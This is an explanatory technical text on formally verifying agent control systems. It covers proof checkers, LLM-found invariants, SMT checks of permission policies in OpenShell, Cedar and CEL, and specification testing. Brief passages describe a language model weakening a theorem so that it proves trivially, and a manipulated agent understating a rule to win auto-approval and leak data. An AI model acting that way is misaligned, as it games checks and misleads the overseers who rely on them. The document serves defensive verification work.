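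In Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether it came from a person, a solver or a language model, because the kernel checks every proof from the axioms. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past such a checker, because the checker is a small amount of verified code.

It is much easier to get a bad axiom past a proof checker. The engineers could "prove" `NeverLate` for Design 1 by declaring line 2.2.2 an axiom, and the checker would accept every inference that followed. Provers also let users mark a step as unfinished and carry on, which is useful during the work but leaves the theorem unproved if the mark is still there at the end. A reviewer should therefore have the tool list the axioms and omitted steps on which a theorem depends.

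The reviewer must also read the theorem and the definitions it uses, because a checked proof shows only that the theorem follows from its definitions and axioms (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). For example, the two bugs described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) were outside what the program's proofs covered.

Anthropic's recent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much a careful project can reduce what readers take on trust. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and omits no steps. The project also compared its theorem with the statement already in Lean's mathematical library and checked the proof with a second, independent kernel. The refund gate's engineers could do all of this except the comparison, because no library contains an agreed statement of `NeverLate`.

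### When no proof turns up

The inductive proof covers every number of requests, which TLC's search does not. But a failure is easier to interpret in TLC, because when TLC finds a violation it prints the run that breaks the rule. When a proof attempt fails, the design may be faulty, the invariant may be too weak, or the solver may have stopped without proving a true claim.

Zhou and Tripakis point out that proving theorems in expressive logics is undecidable, so however long engineers search for a proof without finding one, they cannot conclude that none exists. This is a good reason to search small models first, as Khan did before writing proofs in TLAPS. An engineer who starts with the proof may spend weeks strengthening an invariant for a design that TLC would have refuted in a minute.

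The proof also covers only safety. To show that a stop order eventually takes effect under Design 2, the engineers would need a separate argument, with assumptions that rule out the endless delays described earlier.

### What proofs used to cost

The standard example of how much work such a proof can take is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. (Here "kernel" means the core of an operating system, not the kernel of a proof checker.) According to Kleppmann, as of 2009, proving its 8,700 lines of C correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof and half a person-day per line of code. Tolmach and Klaus say the proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input.

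For a protocol, the closest comparison is the proof of Raft in Verdi, a framework for verifying distributed systems in Rocq. *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (Woos, Wilcox and colleagues, 2016) describes a proof of about 50,000 lines that needed 90 invariants. The main difficulty was keeping the proof up to date, because proving one invariant often meant strengthening others and then repairing the arguments that depended on them. The refund gate proof also required strengthening the invariant, but only once.

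Proofs about models alone take less work. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, proved in Rocq that any transaction accepted by its protocol can pay at least its fees when it runs. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025. Because it covers a model of the protocol, it is a better guide than seL4 to the work needed to verify an agent control system's design. The company now expects that coding agents could do more than 95% of such a proof, but this is a guess.

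### Finding invariants with a language model

Finding an invariant takes more work than checking it. Cao and colleagues write that an expert often needs weeks or months to find one for a distributed protocol. They tested whether a language model could find them instead, and one of their examples, two-phase commit, has the same difficulty as the refund gate.

In two-phase commit, a group of computers decides whether to commit a transaction. Each votes yes or no, and a coordinator then tells them all to commit or abort. One safety rule is that no computer aborts unless a flag records that some computer voted no or failed. If a computer has been told to abort but none has aborted yet and the flag is not set, the rule holds, but the next step can break it. This state is unreachable, and the invariant has to exclude it, as with the refund gate.

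The researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the whole invariant and gave it the model checker's counterexample after each failure. Claude made 44 attempts before it ran out of time. Its candidates had between 13 and 26 parts, many of them correct, but they also contained claims that were too strong. For example, one claim was that the coordinator tells computers to abort only if some computer did not vote yes, but the coordinator may also do this when all of them vote yes and one then crashes. The counterexamples didn't show which part was wrong, so Claude kept switching between similar candidates.

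The researchers' system, IC3Syn, breaks the problem up with an older method called IC3. The method maintains a series of conditions, called frames. Frame 0 describes the starting states, and each later frame must cover every state that the system can reach within the corresponding number of steps. For Design 2 with one request, the search would go roughly like this:

1. Frame 1 begins as `NeverLate`. The solver looks for a state in frame 1 from which one step makes `late` true, and finds "checked, halted, not late".
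2. It then looks for a starting state that leads to this state in one step. There is none, so it is safe to exclude the state from frame 1.
3. The language model proposes conditions that would exclude it, such as "no request is checked while the gate is halted". The controlling program keeps only proposals that pass its checks.
4. Frame 1 now contains no state from which a step breaks `NeverLate`. The program creates frame 2 and copies into it every condition that is still true after any step from frame 1. All of them are, so the two frames are equal, and the condition they share is inductive.

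If the backward search in point 2 had reached a starting state, it would have found a real violation. The language model's role is to turn one bad state into a general rule. Ordinary IC3 does this mechanically for true-or-false variables, but the method doesn't carry over easily to the sets and functions of TLA+.

On two-phase commit, IC3Syn found an invariant in 171 seconds and called the language model only twice. The invariant had 11 conditions besides the safety rule, and the program reduced those 11 to eight. This is a single comparison using a language model that newer ones have since overtaken, so it doesn't establish that the direct approach will always fail. Stronger evidence for IC3Syn is that it found invariants for all 29 protocols tested, including an industrial protocol for changing which servers belong to a group, which none of four earlier tools had solved.

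The search runs on models of fixed size, so an invariant it finds could be inductive for three servers but not for four. For instance, if the language model never finds a suitable rule, the program can exclude the bad states one by one, and those exclusions may not apply to a model of another size. Cao and colleagues therefore proved in TLAPS that each of the 29 invariants is inductive for any number of participants.

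### Writing the proof with a language model

Zhou and Tripakis address the next step, proving a stated claim in TLAPS. Their system first tries to prove the claim directly. If that fails, a language model proposes simpler claims, and TLAPS checks that together they imply the original. The system then repeats this process for each simpler claim until the provers have accepted all of them. If any of them remains unproved, the whole attempt fails.

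The language model writes only the claims, in a fixed format, because models such as o3-mini and Gemini often made syntax errors when generating complete TLA+ proofs. Checking each level before going further also keeps an early mistake from invalidating later steps. On 119 theorems from mathematics and from inductive proofs about protocols, the method consistently did better than using either TLAPS or a language model to produce the whole proof at once. For the refund gate, the method might split `<1>2` into the five cases of the hand argument.

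A language model that is allowed to edit the formal model or the theorem could, for example, merge `Check` and `Pay` into one step. `NeverLate` would then be simple to prove, but the proof would not apply to the software. The engineers should freeze both files before the work starts and check at the end that neither has changed. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar safeguard in Google DeepMind's system of the same name, which accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against a specification that people have approved.

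### Proofs about compiled programs

The largest recent project verified finished software rather than models of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The team started with existing fuzz tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. They turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude took a few weeks to prove this for 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library.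 Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. But length is a poor measure of achievement, because a program can write very long-winded proofs, and proving that software never crashes is a much weaker result than proving, as seL4 did, that it does exactly what the specification requires.

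The work also exposed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude wrote fixes for these errors. In a separate part of the project, Claude proved a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

The theorems describe each program as a single thread, with all its libraries built in, running on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a modeled version of Linux. They don't cover multiple threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or hardware faults. Anthropic could not complete proofs for some targets and published only their specifications.

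Two of these limits matter for the refund gate. Its fault is a race between a supervisor and a payment, and a theorem about a single-threaded program reading one input would not reveal it. The fuzz tests also supplied the properties to prove, because every library should avoid crashing. Rules about approvals and stop orders differ from company to company, so someone has to write them.

Chaudhuri and colleagues come closer to what a control system needs, because they proved that a protocol's properties hold in the code that runs it. The code was libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol, and the properties include the secrecy of the exchange that sets up a conversation. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People have to trust only those 26,000 lines, but reading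 them carefully is still a substantial job.

Most business software runs on x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to describe formally than RISC-V's. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports an end-to-end proof of a complete Linux program on x86. Language models produced the proof with guidance from human experts. Because the proof is about the compiled program, it doesn't rely on the compiler being free of bugs.

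### Is verification becoming mainstream?

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, mainly for economic reasons. For most systems, he argued, bugs had cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. But language models were becoming good at writing proofs, and if they produced nonsense, the checker would reject it and they could try again. Companies would also have more reason to want proofs, since people could then avoid reviewing large amounts of AI-written code.

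The results of 2026 support the part about cost. The work on 123 libraries took a few weeks, and would have taken far longer at seL4's rate of half a person-day per line. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, goes further and says that AI has already made formal verification mainstream, citing the growing number of startups and the interest among people who build coding tools. These are evidence of enthusiasm more than of use. Neither shows what share of ordinary software has a proof, and the biggest projects so far come from AI companies and verification specialists.

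Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move from writing proofs to deciding what to prove, and thought this would still be progress because a specification is much easier to write than a proof. Keles is also optimistic about verification, but has little confidence in the phrase "formally verified", because people use it for many different things and verified systems can still have bugs. If the refund gate is described this way, it is useful to ask which theorem was proved and under what assumptions, because Design 2 could provably satisfy `NeverLate` and still pay the wrong customer.

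## Checking permission rules with a logic solver

Model checking and inductive proof both follow a system from one state to the next. Some rules in an agent control system don't need this, because they apply to each tool call separately. For example, whether a call satisfies the rule "The agent may refund at most $100" depends only on the amount in that call. Engineers can check this rule for every possible amount with a single query to an SMT solver.

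Checking rules with a solver is most useful when permissions change often. An agent that lacks a permission can propose a new rule, and a person then has to work out what the rule would allow. If the company has set a limit that no permission rule may exceed, a solver can check the proposal against it in a fraction of a second.

### Looking for a call above the ceiling

Suppose the shop's ceiling allows refunds of at most $100. The agent proposes that the gate should pay a refund if it is at most $100, or if the customer has gold status. Let $a$ be the amount in whole dollars and let $g$ mean that the customer is gold:

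$$\text{Ceiling}(a,g):\ a \leq 100 \qquad\qquad \text{New}(a,g):\ a \leq 100 \,\lor\, g$$

The proposal stays within the ceiling if every call that meets the new rule also meets the ceiling. Nobody can try every amount, so the solver looks for an exception, a call that meets the new rule and not the ceiling:

$$(a \leq 100 \,\lor\, g) \;\land\; \neg(a \leq 100)$$

The solver first treats "$a \leq 100$" and "$g$" as two unknowns that can be true or false. The second half of the formula makes "$a \leq 100$" false, so $g$ has to be true. The solver's arithmetic procedure then looks for a whole number above 100 and finds 101, which gives a $101 refund to a gold customer as the counterexample. Another solver might return $5,000, which is equally good. Ordinary tests could easily miss this case because small refunds to gold customers and large refunds to everyone else get the same result under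 both rules.

If the agent now proposes "at most $50, or at most $100 for gold customers", the formula becomes

$$\bigl(a \leq 50 \,\lor\, (g \land a \leq 100)\bigr) \;\land\; a > 100$$

An amount above 100 makes both alternatives false, so no values satisfy the formula and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". The new rule therefore stays within the ceiling for every amount and every customer.

The check covers only calls that the formula can express, and this formula doesn't include currency. If the gate also pays refunds in pounds, a refund of £100 passes the check although it is worth more than $100. The check would also accept a rule that, perhaps because of a typing mistake, refuses every refund, since such a rule never allows a refund above the ceiling.

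Companies used logic solvers to check permission rules before they had agents to control. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that Amazon's Zelkova runs a billion times a day to check who has access to customers' cloud resources. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) presents the permission changes of long-running agents as the same problem in a new setting.

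### OpenShell's policy prover

Watson's article is about OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, which are restricted environments. A supervisor program outside the agent's workload checks each outbound network request against a policy. It can allow a read and block a write to the same service, as NVIDIA explains. When the supervisor blocks a request, the agent can ask for a change, and NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes the procedure:

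1. The supervisor returns the details of the blocked request, including the program that made it, the host, the port, the HTTP method (such as GET for reading or PUT for writing) and the path.
2. The agent submits a proposed rule, which should allow one method on the smallest path that is enough for the task.
3. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the rule. The agent can use the reason for a rejection to write a narrower one.
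4. After an approval, OpenShell loads the new policy into the running sandbox and the agent tries again.

Waiting for a developer slows the agent down. A draft code change from May 2026, by zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, lets OpenShell approve some proposals automatically. The gateway, the program that manages the sandboxes, merges the proposed rule into the existing policy and runs the policy prover on the result. The prover, which uses the Z3 solver, reports four kinds of new permission:

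| Finding | What the proposed rule would newly allow |
|---|---|
| Link-local reach | Contact with a range of network addresses at which cloud providers often hand out credentials |
| Uninspected protocol with a credential | A program such as `ssh`, whose traffic OpenShell cannot inspect, reaching a host for which the sandbox holds a credential |
| New credentialed reach | A program using a credential at a host and port it could not reach that way before |
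| New capability | Another HTTP method for a program that already had credentialed access |

Any finding sends the proposal to a reviewer. If there are none and the operator has turned on automatic approval, the gateway approves the change in about a second. By default, every proposal waits for a person. In zredlined's demonstration, an agent asked to read a public file without a credential, and the gateway approved the request automatically. The agent then asked to write a file to GitHub. The prover reported new credentialed reach, and the request waited until a script standing in for the reviewer approved it.

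The agent also explains in words why it wants the change, but according to OpenShell's design notes, that explanation isn't enough to decide on the change, because a compromised or confused agent can understate what a rule permits. The design also leaves severity scores out of the prover, because the policy alone doesn't show what task the agent is doing. A write to GitHub may be routine when an agent is publishing a release and alarming when it is supposed to be analyzing data.

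The draft describes a change with no findings as "provably safe under the model", but the model is narrow. Three of the four findings require a credential. With automatic approval on, a manipulated agent could therefore get permission to send customers' addresses to an unfamiliar public website, as long as the sandbox held no credential for that site. An earlier version of the prover, which zredlined introduced in *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver*, did check whether data could leave the sandbox. Comparing each proposal with the policy already in force also lets permissions grow through a series of approved changes.

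A fixed maximum policy deals with both problems if it lists the permitted sites. A second draft, *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover* (zredlined, 2026), checks whether a proposed policy allows anything outside a maximum policy that security staff have approved. The solver's unknowns are the program, host, port, protocol layer, method and path of a network request. The draft translates wildcards such as "any file under `docs/`" into patterns that Z3 can compare.

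The protocol layer exists because a program with a raw connection to a host can send anything through it. If the ceiling permits only inspected web requests to a host, a proposal for a raw connection to the same host and port exceeds the ceiling. The draft also includes an experimental budget for each change. A rule for one exact address uses little of this budget, but a broad wildcard or a switch from inspected to raw traffic uses enough to trigger a review.

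This encoding omits several parts of OpenShell's policy language, including rules that deny access, conditions on query parameters, IP address ranges, and controls on MCP tools. The check withholds approval in these cases, which is safe but limits what it can do for a control system like the shop's. If the agent requested refunds through an MCP tool, the prover could not yet compare two rules about that tool. The May draft also doesn't distinguish a credential that can only read from one that can write.

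### Cedar and the proof of its checker

OpenShell is now adopting Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for permission rules. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives decidable comparison of policies as one of the reasons: an algorithm exists that can always determine whether one policy allows anything that another forbids. In Cedar, the agent's first proposal might look like this:

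```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount <= 100 || resource.customerIsGold
};
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` policy applies to it and no `forbid` policy does. If no policy applies, Cedar denies the request.

The answer from a solver is only as good as the translation from policy to formula, and small details of the language can spoil the translation. Suppose the engineers permit all refunds and then forbid the large ones, with the limit in cents:

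```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount * 100 > 10000 };
```

In ordinary arithmetic this is exactly the $100 ceiling. But Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits, so for amounts above about $92 quadrillion the multiplication overflows and produces an error. A `forbid` policy applies only if its condition is true, so after an error it doesn't apply, and the `permit` policy lets the refund through. No customer would ask for such a sum, but a language model can write any number in a tool call. A solver working from a translation that used ordinary arithmetic would miss this violation.

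Torlak reports that error handling caused subtle bugs during the translator's development, and that the proofs caught them. SymCert is a framework, written in Lean, for building analyses of Cedar policies together with proofs that the analyses are sound and complete. An analysis is sound if there is no violation whenever it reports none, and complete if every violation it reports can occur.

Completeness takes extra work because a solver can return an impossible situation. In Torlak's example of a course website, the solver's answer included a course category that was its own ancestor. SymCert repairs such details before showing the counterexample, and a proof guarantees that the repaired version still violates the property. All of these proofs assume that the SMT solver is correct.

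Torlak used SymCert to build five analyses for a service at Amazon. One answers the ceiling question by checking whether a second policy allows everything that the first allows. Another finds policies that deny every request, so it would catch the typing mistake that the ceiling check accepts. Writing all five analyses took less than an hour and proving them took seven hours, but the shared components had already taken about 660 hours, three quarters of them spent on proofs. On eight sample applications, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the analyses found redundant or overlapping policies in three of the applications.

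The service runs a separate version written in the programming language Rust. The proofs cover the Lean version, and Amazon compares the two every day on random inputs.

Amazon has also begun to offer automated reasoning about agents' permissions as a product. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes a preview released in December. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Greenlight then flags conflicting rules and any route to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the company can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Software outside the agent's harness enforces the approved rules on each tool call, so the agent cannot edit them.

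### Google's verifier for CEL

Many companies already have rules in other languages, such as Google's Common Expression Language (CEL). Developers use CEL to write short conditions that other software evaluates, such as rules for what may run on a cluster of servers. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (August 2026) introduced a verifier for CEL that also uses Z3.

One of its checks is whether two expressions always give the same result, which helps when a coding agent has tidied up an old rule. In Google's example, the original rule allows port 80 or port 443, in both cases only in production. The agent shortens it to

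```
is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

CEL applies "and" (`&&`) before "or" (`||`), so the shorter rule allows port 443 everywhere. The verifier returns port 443 outside production as a counterexample. To fix the rule, the agent only has to put brackets around the two ports.

Developers can also state a property as an assumption and an assertion. For the refund ceiling, they would assume that the amount is above $100 and assert that the rule returns "false". The verifier then runs the same search as before, looking for a call that meets the assumption but breaks the assertion.

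CEL lets developers add their own functions, which the verifier may be unable to interpret. If a possible violation depends on one of them, the result is "Inconclusive". Google can therefore promise that every reported violation is real, but a company that approves rules automatically should reject any rule whose result is "Inconclusive". For lists nested inside other lists, the developer sets how deep the search goes, so a pass there is probably closer to the result of a bounded search than to a proof.

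### Eleven refunds of $100

Suppose the shop also caps refunds at $1,000 a day. Eleven refunds of $100 are each within the per-refund ceiling, but they total $1,100. A rule that depends only on the current call must give the eleventh request the same result as the first, so it cannot enforce the cap without also blocking the ten refunds that fit under it.

The gate could keep a running total $t$ and pass it to the rule along with the amount $a$. The rule would then be $t + a \leq 1000$, and a solver could compare it with other rules by treating $t$ as one more unknown. But the solver could not show that $t$ is up to date. If the total is $900 when two requests for $100 arrive together, both checks may read $900 and pass, and the shop pays out $1,100. This is the same race as between `Check` and `Halt` in Design 1, and the engineers need a state machine to find it.

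Once $t$ is a variable in the state machine, the cap becomes an invariant, $t \leq 1000$. If the gate checks the rule and adds the amount to the total in a single step, the invariant is inductive, because the gate can take that step only when the new total is at most $1,000. If the gate checks and adds in separate steps, TLC will find a run that exceeds the cap.

Stop orders and rules about the order of events (temporal policies) need state for the same reason. Developers of policy engines are starting to add it. *Tether* (2026) presents a machine-verified engine whose policies refer to a security state that changes as the agent works. Raman cites a path to temporal policies as another reason for choosing Cedar.

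The shop's engineers can still keep the two kinds of check separate. In the TLA+ model, they can define `Allowed` as the set of requests that meet the permission rule and add the condition `r \in Allowed` to the `Check` step. An extra condition can only remove runs, so Design 2 still satisfies `NeverLate` whatever the set contains. The owner can then lower the ceiling from $100 to $50, or let a solver approve a narrower rule, without anyone repeating the proof about stop orders.

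## Testing whether the specification says what was meant

Model checkers, solvers and proof checkers compare formal statements with one another. The comparison can succeed even if the statements don't describe the system the engineers had in mind, and some mistakes in the statements make success more likely.

Suppose an engineer typing Design 2 of the refund gate gives `Approve(r)` the condition `phase[r] = "Pending"`, with a capital P. No request is ever in a phase of that name, so the clerk can't approve anything and the gate never pays a refund. `NeverLate` is therefore true. With three requests, TLC finds 16 states instead of 189 and reports no error. The inductive proof still works for any number of requests. The deadlock check, used with the extra step that lets a halted gate stay as it is, also passes, because a supervisor can still give a stop order while every request is stuck. In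 Design 1, the same typo would have hidden the late payment.

### Passing for the wrong reason

The mistyped gate passes because the model never reaches a state in which anything could go wrong. Contradictory assumptions have the same effect. Suppose the engineers use a solver to check that a permission rule rejects every refund above $100. They assume that the amount is above $100 and within the shop's price range, which somebody enters as $5 to $50 instead of $5 to $500. No amount meets both assumptions, so the solver can't find a refund that the rule wrongly approves, and it reports success. It would do the same for a rule that approves every refund. To catch this mistake, the engineers can first have the solver look for any call that meets all the assumptions.

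Sometimes the property is too weak. Design 1 makes late payments but still satisfies the invariant `late => halted`, so an engineer who checked that formula instead of `NeverLate` would see a pass. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ordinary code, a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. Its contract, the formal statement of what the function requires and guarantees, fixed the length of the result but did not require the result to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the contract would accept [9] as a result.

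That contract was for Verus, a verifier for programs in the language Rust. A Verus contract has a precondition $P$, which describes the permitted inputs, and a postcondition $Q$, which describes the acceptable results. In the extreme cases

$$P \equiv \text{false} \qquad \text{or} \qquad Q \equiv \text{true}$$

the contract either permits no input or accepts every result, and any program satisfies it. Wang and colleagues detect these cases by asking Verus to prove the two equivalences. If either proof succeeds, the contract is worthless.

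A specification can also be too strong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both faults with a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number is absent. A postcondition is too weak if it accepts any position where the number occurs, and too strong if it doesn't allow −1. A correct program will fail the overly strong check, so somebody will investigate. An overly strong precondition is harder to notice. If it requires every number in the list to be different, a program can pass even though it gives wrong answers for lists with repeated numbers.

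### Testing the refund gate's specification

The engineers should begin by confirming that the gate can do its job. They can do this by declaring the opposite to be an invariant and hoping that it fails:

```
NothingPaid == \A r \in Requests : phase[r] # "done"
```

TLC reports a violation for the correct Design 2 and prints the run Propose, Approve, Check, Pay. It reports no error for the mistyped version, which here indicates a mistake in the specification. The engineers can repeat the test for each outcome the shop relies on, for example that the gate can pay every request and that a supervisor can halt it after a payment. The liveness property "every proposed refund is eventually paid" would also expose the typing mistake, but even the correct gate satisfies it only under assumptions about what the clerk and the supervisor do.

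TLC can also report how often it took each kind of step. For Design 2 with one request, the number of reachable states in which each step is possible is:

| Step | Correct model | Mistyped `Approve` |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | 2 | 2 |
| Approve | 2 | 0 |
| Check | 1 | 0 |
| Pay | 1 | 0 |
| Halt | 4 | 2 |

The zeros begin at the faulty definition, so this report shows both that there is a mistake and where it is. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well language models write TLA+, uses the same information for one of its scores, the share of steps in a TLA+ model that TLC takes without an error. But a count above zero is only weak evidence that a definition is right, because a step can happen in some states and still be impossible in the one that matters.

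The next test is to break the model on purpose and confirm that the check fails. A deliberately broken copy is called a *negative model*. For Design 2, the engineers could try three changes:

- Remove the line that makes `Halt` wait. This restores Design 1, and TLC should print the five-step run that ends in a late payment.
- Remove the condition `~halted` from `Check`. TLC should print a run in which a halted gate checks and pays an approved refund.
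- Let `Check` accept pending requests as well as approved ones. TLC finds no violation.

The last result is correct, because `NeverLate` covers stop orders, not approvals. But it shows that nothing in the specification would catch a gate that pays without approval. To catch that, the engineers need a second invariant, like `PaidWasApproved` from the session example, and a variable that records what the clerk approved. Negative models also expose the mistyped `Approve`, because with that mistake even the first two changes produce no violation.

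Small concrete examples can test a property in a similar way. Microsoft Research's *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) does this for a sorting function, whose specification should be precise enough to prove that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. A specification that required only an ordered result would fail this test because it would also allow 1, 1, 1. Microsoft Research recommends such tests because even careful reading can miss subtle gaps.

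Every test so far compares the specification only with what its author thought of testing, so someone else should also read the formulas and restate each invariant in prose, without seeing the original description. For `NeverLate` in Design 2, a careful reader might write: "The gate has never made a payment after a `Halt` step, and a `Halt` step can't happen while a request is in the phase 'checked'." The supervisor can compare this with the engineers' original promise that a stop order may come at any time and that the gate pays nothing afterwards. The two differ, because in Design 2 a supervisor may click "stop" and then see a refund go out. The shop can then decide whether that is acceptable.

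One reader may not be enough to judge whether a formal specification says what was meant. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), three people compared mathematical statements with their translations into Lean. One statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The translation was false because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix met every condition without containing the identity. The three reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

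### OpenClaw's models of its own controls

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people use through messaging apps. Its developers wrote TLA+ models of parts of its control system and made negative models a regular part of the work. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)*, in its version of late October 2026, lists eight claims with 18 checks that should pass and 17 that should fail. The following claims concern approvals, pairing (the procedure by which a new person gets permission to message the agent) and the separation of conversations:

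| Subject | Claim about the model | Should pass | Should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | A command runs on a connected device only if the device declares it, the list of allowed commands includes it and, where the operator has configured this, someone approves it live. Nobody can reuse an approval. | 2 | 2 |
| Pairing | Requests expire, the number waiting never exceeds a cap, and repeated requests create no duplicates, even when requests overlap. | 6 | 6 |
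| Session isolation | Direct messages from different people stay in separate sessions unless the operator has linked or configured them otherwise. | 3 | 3 |

The pairing cap involves a race like the refund gate's. Suppose the cap is three and two requests are waiting when two more arrive together. If the software counts the waiting requests and adds the new one in separate steps, it may count two waiting requests both times and add both new ones, leaving four. OpenClaw's passing model counts and adds in a single step. The negative model separates the steps, and TLC should then find a run that exceeds the cap. Including a faulty model is good practice because it shows that the invariant can detect the error the design is meant to prevent. It doesn't show that the invariant would detect other errors, and OpenClaw describes the planted fault in only this one of its 17 negative models.

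Restating the claims in prose reveals some important exceptions. Approval is necessary only "when configured", so the claim still holds if an operator has turned approvals off and the agent runs allowed commands without asking anyone. Session isolation has a similar exception, because OpenClaw by default puts all direct messages into one shared session, a setting meant for an agent with a single owner. Operators of shared inboxes are meant to choose a setting that separates people, and OpenClaw's security audit recommends this when it detects several users. An operator who saw only the heading "session isolation" could easily assume that the default setting already separates people.

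OpenClaw acknowledges that TLC's results are bounded and that the models can drift from the agent's TypeScript code. Some claims also assume that the operator has deployed and configured the agent correctly, which is a substantial assumption for software that people install on their own computers.

A larger problem is that outsiders lost access to the models, which were in a separate repository. The project was earlier called *Clawdbot*, and *clawdbot formal models*, a copy of the repository's introduction from January 2026, describes a script that extracted tool groups and alternative tool names from the agent's source code so that a check could compare them with the model. In July, OpenClaw still described the repository as maintained, but by late October it was no longer publicly reachable, and OpenClaw had withdrawn the instructions for repeating the checks. The checks also did not run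 automatically when someone changed the agent's code. In May, OpenClaw's stated long-term goal was a machine-checked argument that the agent enforces its intended security policy, but the October version narrowed this to "specific highest-risk paths".

An outsider can conclude that the developers chose sensible rules and thought about how each might fail. But an outsider can't tell whether the formulas match the prose, what bounds TLC used, or whether the passing models ever reach the interesting states. They also can't tell whether the negative models fail for the intended reason, or whether the current code still resembles any of the models. So the list is better used as a plan for testing than as evidence of security. For example, a tester could send a running copy of OpenClaw many pairing requests at once and count how many it accepts. A stronger conclusion would require the developers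 to publish the models, the configuration files, TLC's output and the version of the code that the models describe.

### When a language model writes the specification

Language models now write many specifications, and the results usually look professional. *SysMoBench* measures how well these specifications describe real systems. It gives a language model the source code of one of eleven systems and scores the resulting TLA+ on syntax, whether TLC can run it, conformance with recordings of the real system, and invariants that the researchers supply. In the original 2025 tests, language models did well on a simple lock of about 200 lines. On etcd, a widely used data store that runs the Raft protocol, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the conformance stage from a plain prompt, and it scored 8%.

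*Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+*, a May 2026 SIGOPS article by the benchmark's developers, reports that newer language models wrote nearly perfect syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. The developers had begun the project after asking Claude for a specification of etcd's version of Raft. The result passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper and had little to do with etcd. A team that checked it would have learned that Raft's published design satisfies its invariants, but not whether etcd's version does.

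Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper's leader election had more specific faults. In the real code, a server that receives a second vote from another server overwrites the first. The specification kept both, so it reached states that ZooKeeper never enters. It also let a server handle a message only if the message's election number was no higher than the server's own. In the real code, a server that receives a higher number first raises its own number and then handles the message. This happens in every election, but the specification ruled it out. A coverage report might not reveal the fault, because servers in the specification still handle messages with lower or equal numbers.

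The conformance score may exaggerate how bad these specifications are. muratbuffalo (2026), in a blog post also called *SysMoBench*, asks whether the score penalizes good abstraction, since a line-by-line translation of the code will match recordings more easily than a model that leaves out irrelevant detail. The objection has some merit, because a model with coarser steps than the recordings can fail the conformance check. However, the benchmark specifies which operations the language model should include and leave out, and ZooKeeper's overwritten votes are a relevant detail.

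Better tools have since raised the scores a good deal. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, describe a system in which coding agents write a specification, test it against recordings and TLC, and revise it. They applied the benchmark's four scores to five further systems:

| | Syntax | Runs in TLC | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% |
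| The same, with standard TLA+ tools | 100% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Specula also achieved full conformance and invariant scores on the original eleven systems. The 46% average therefore no longer reflects what agents can do, although the results for plain Claude Code suggest that a single request is still unreliable. The perfect scores measure Specula's models but not its choice of properties, because the researchers wrote the invariants for this comparison by hand. When Specula wrote its own invariants for 48 systems, it had to revise some for 36 of them. One invariant required that the two gateways of a network link never both be on standby. This was too strong, because both can be on standby briefly while one takes over from the other, and Specula needed four revisions to get it right.

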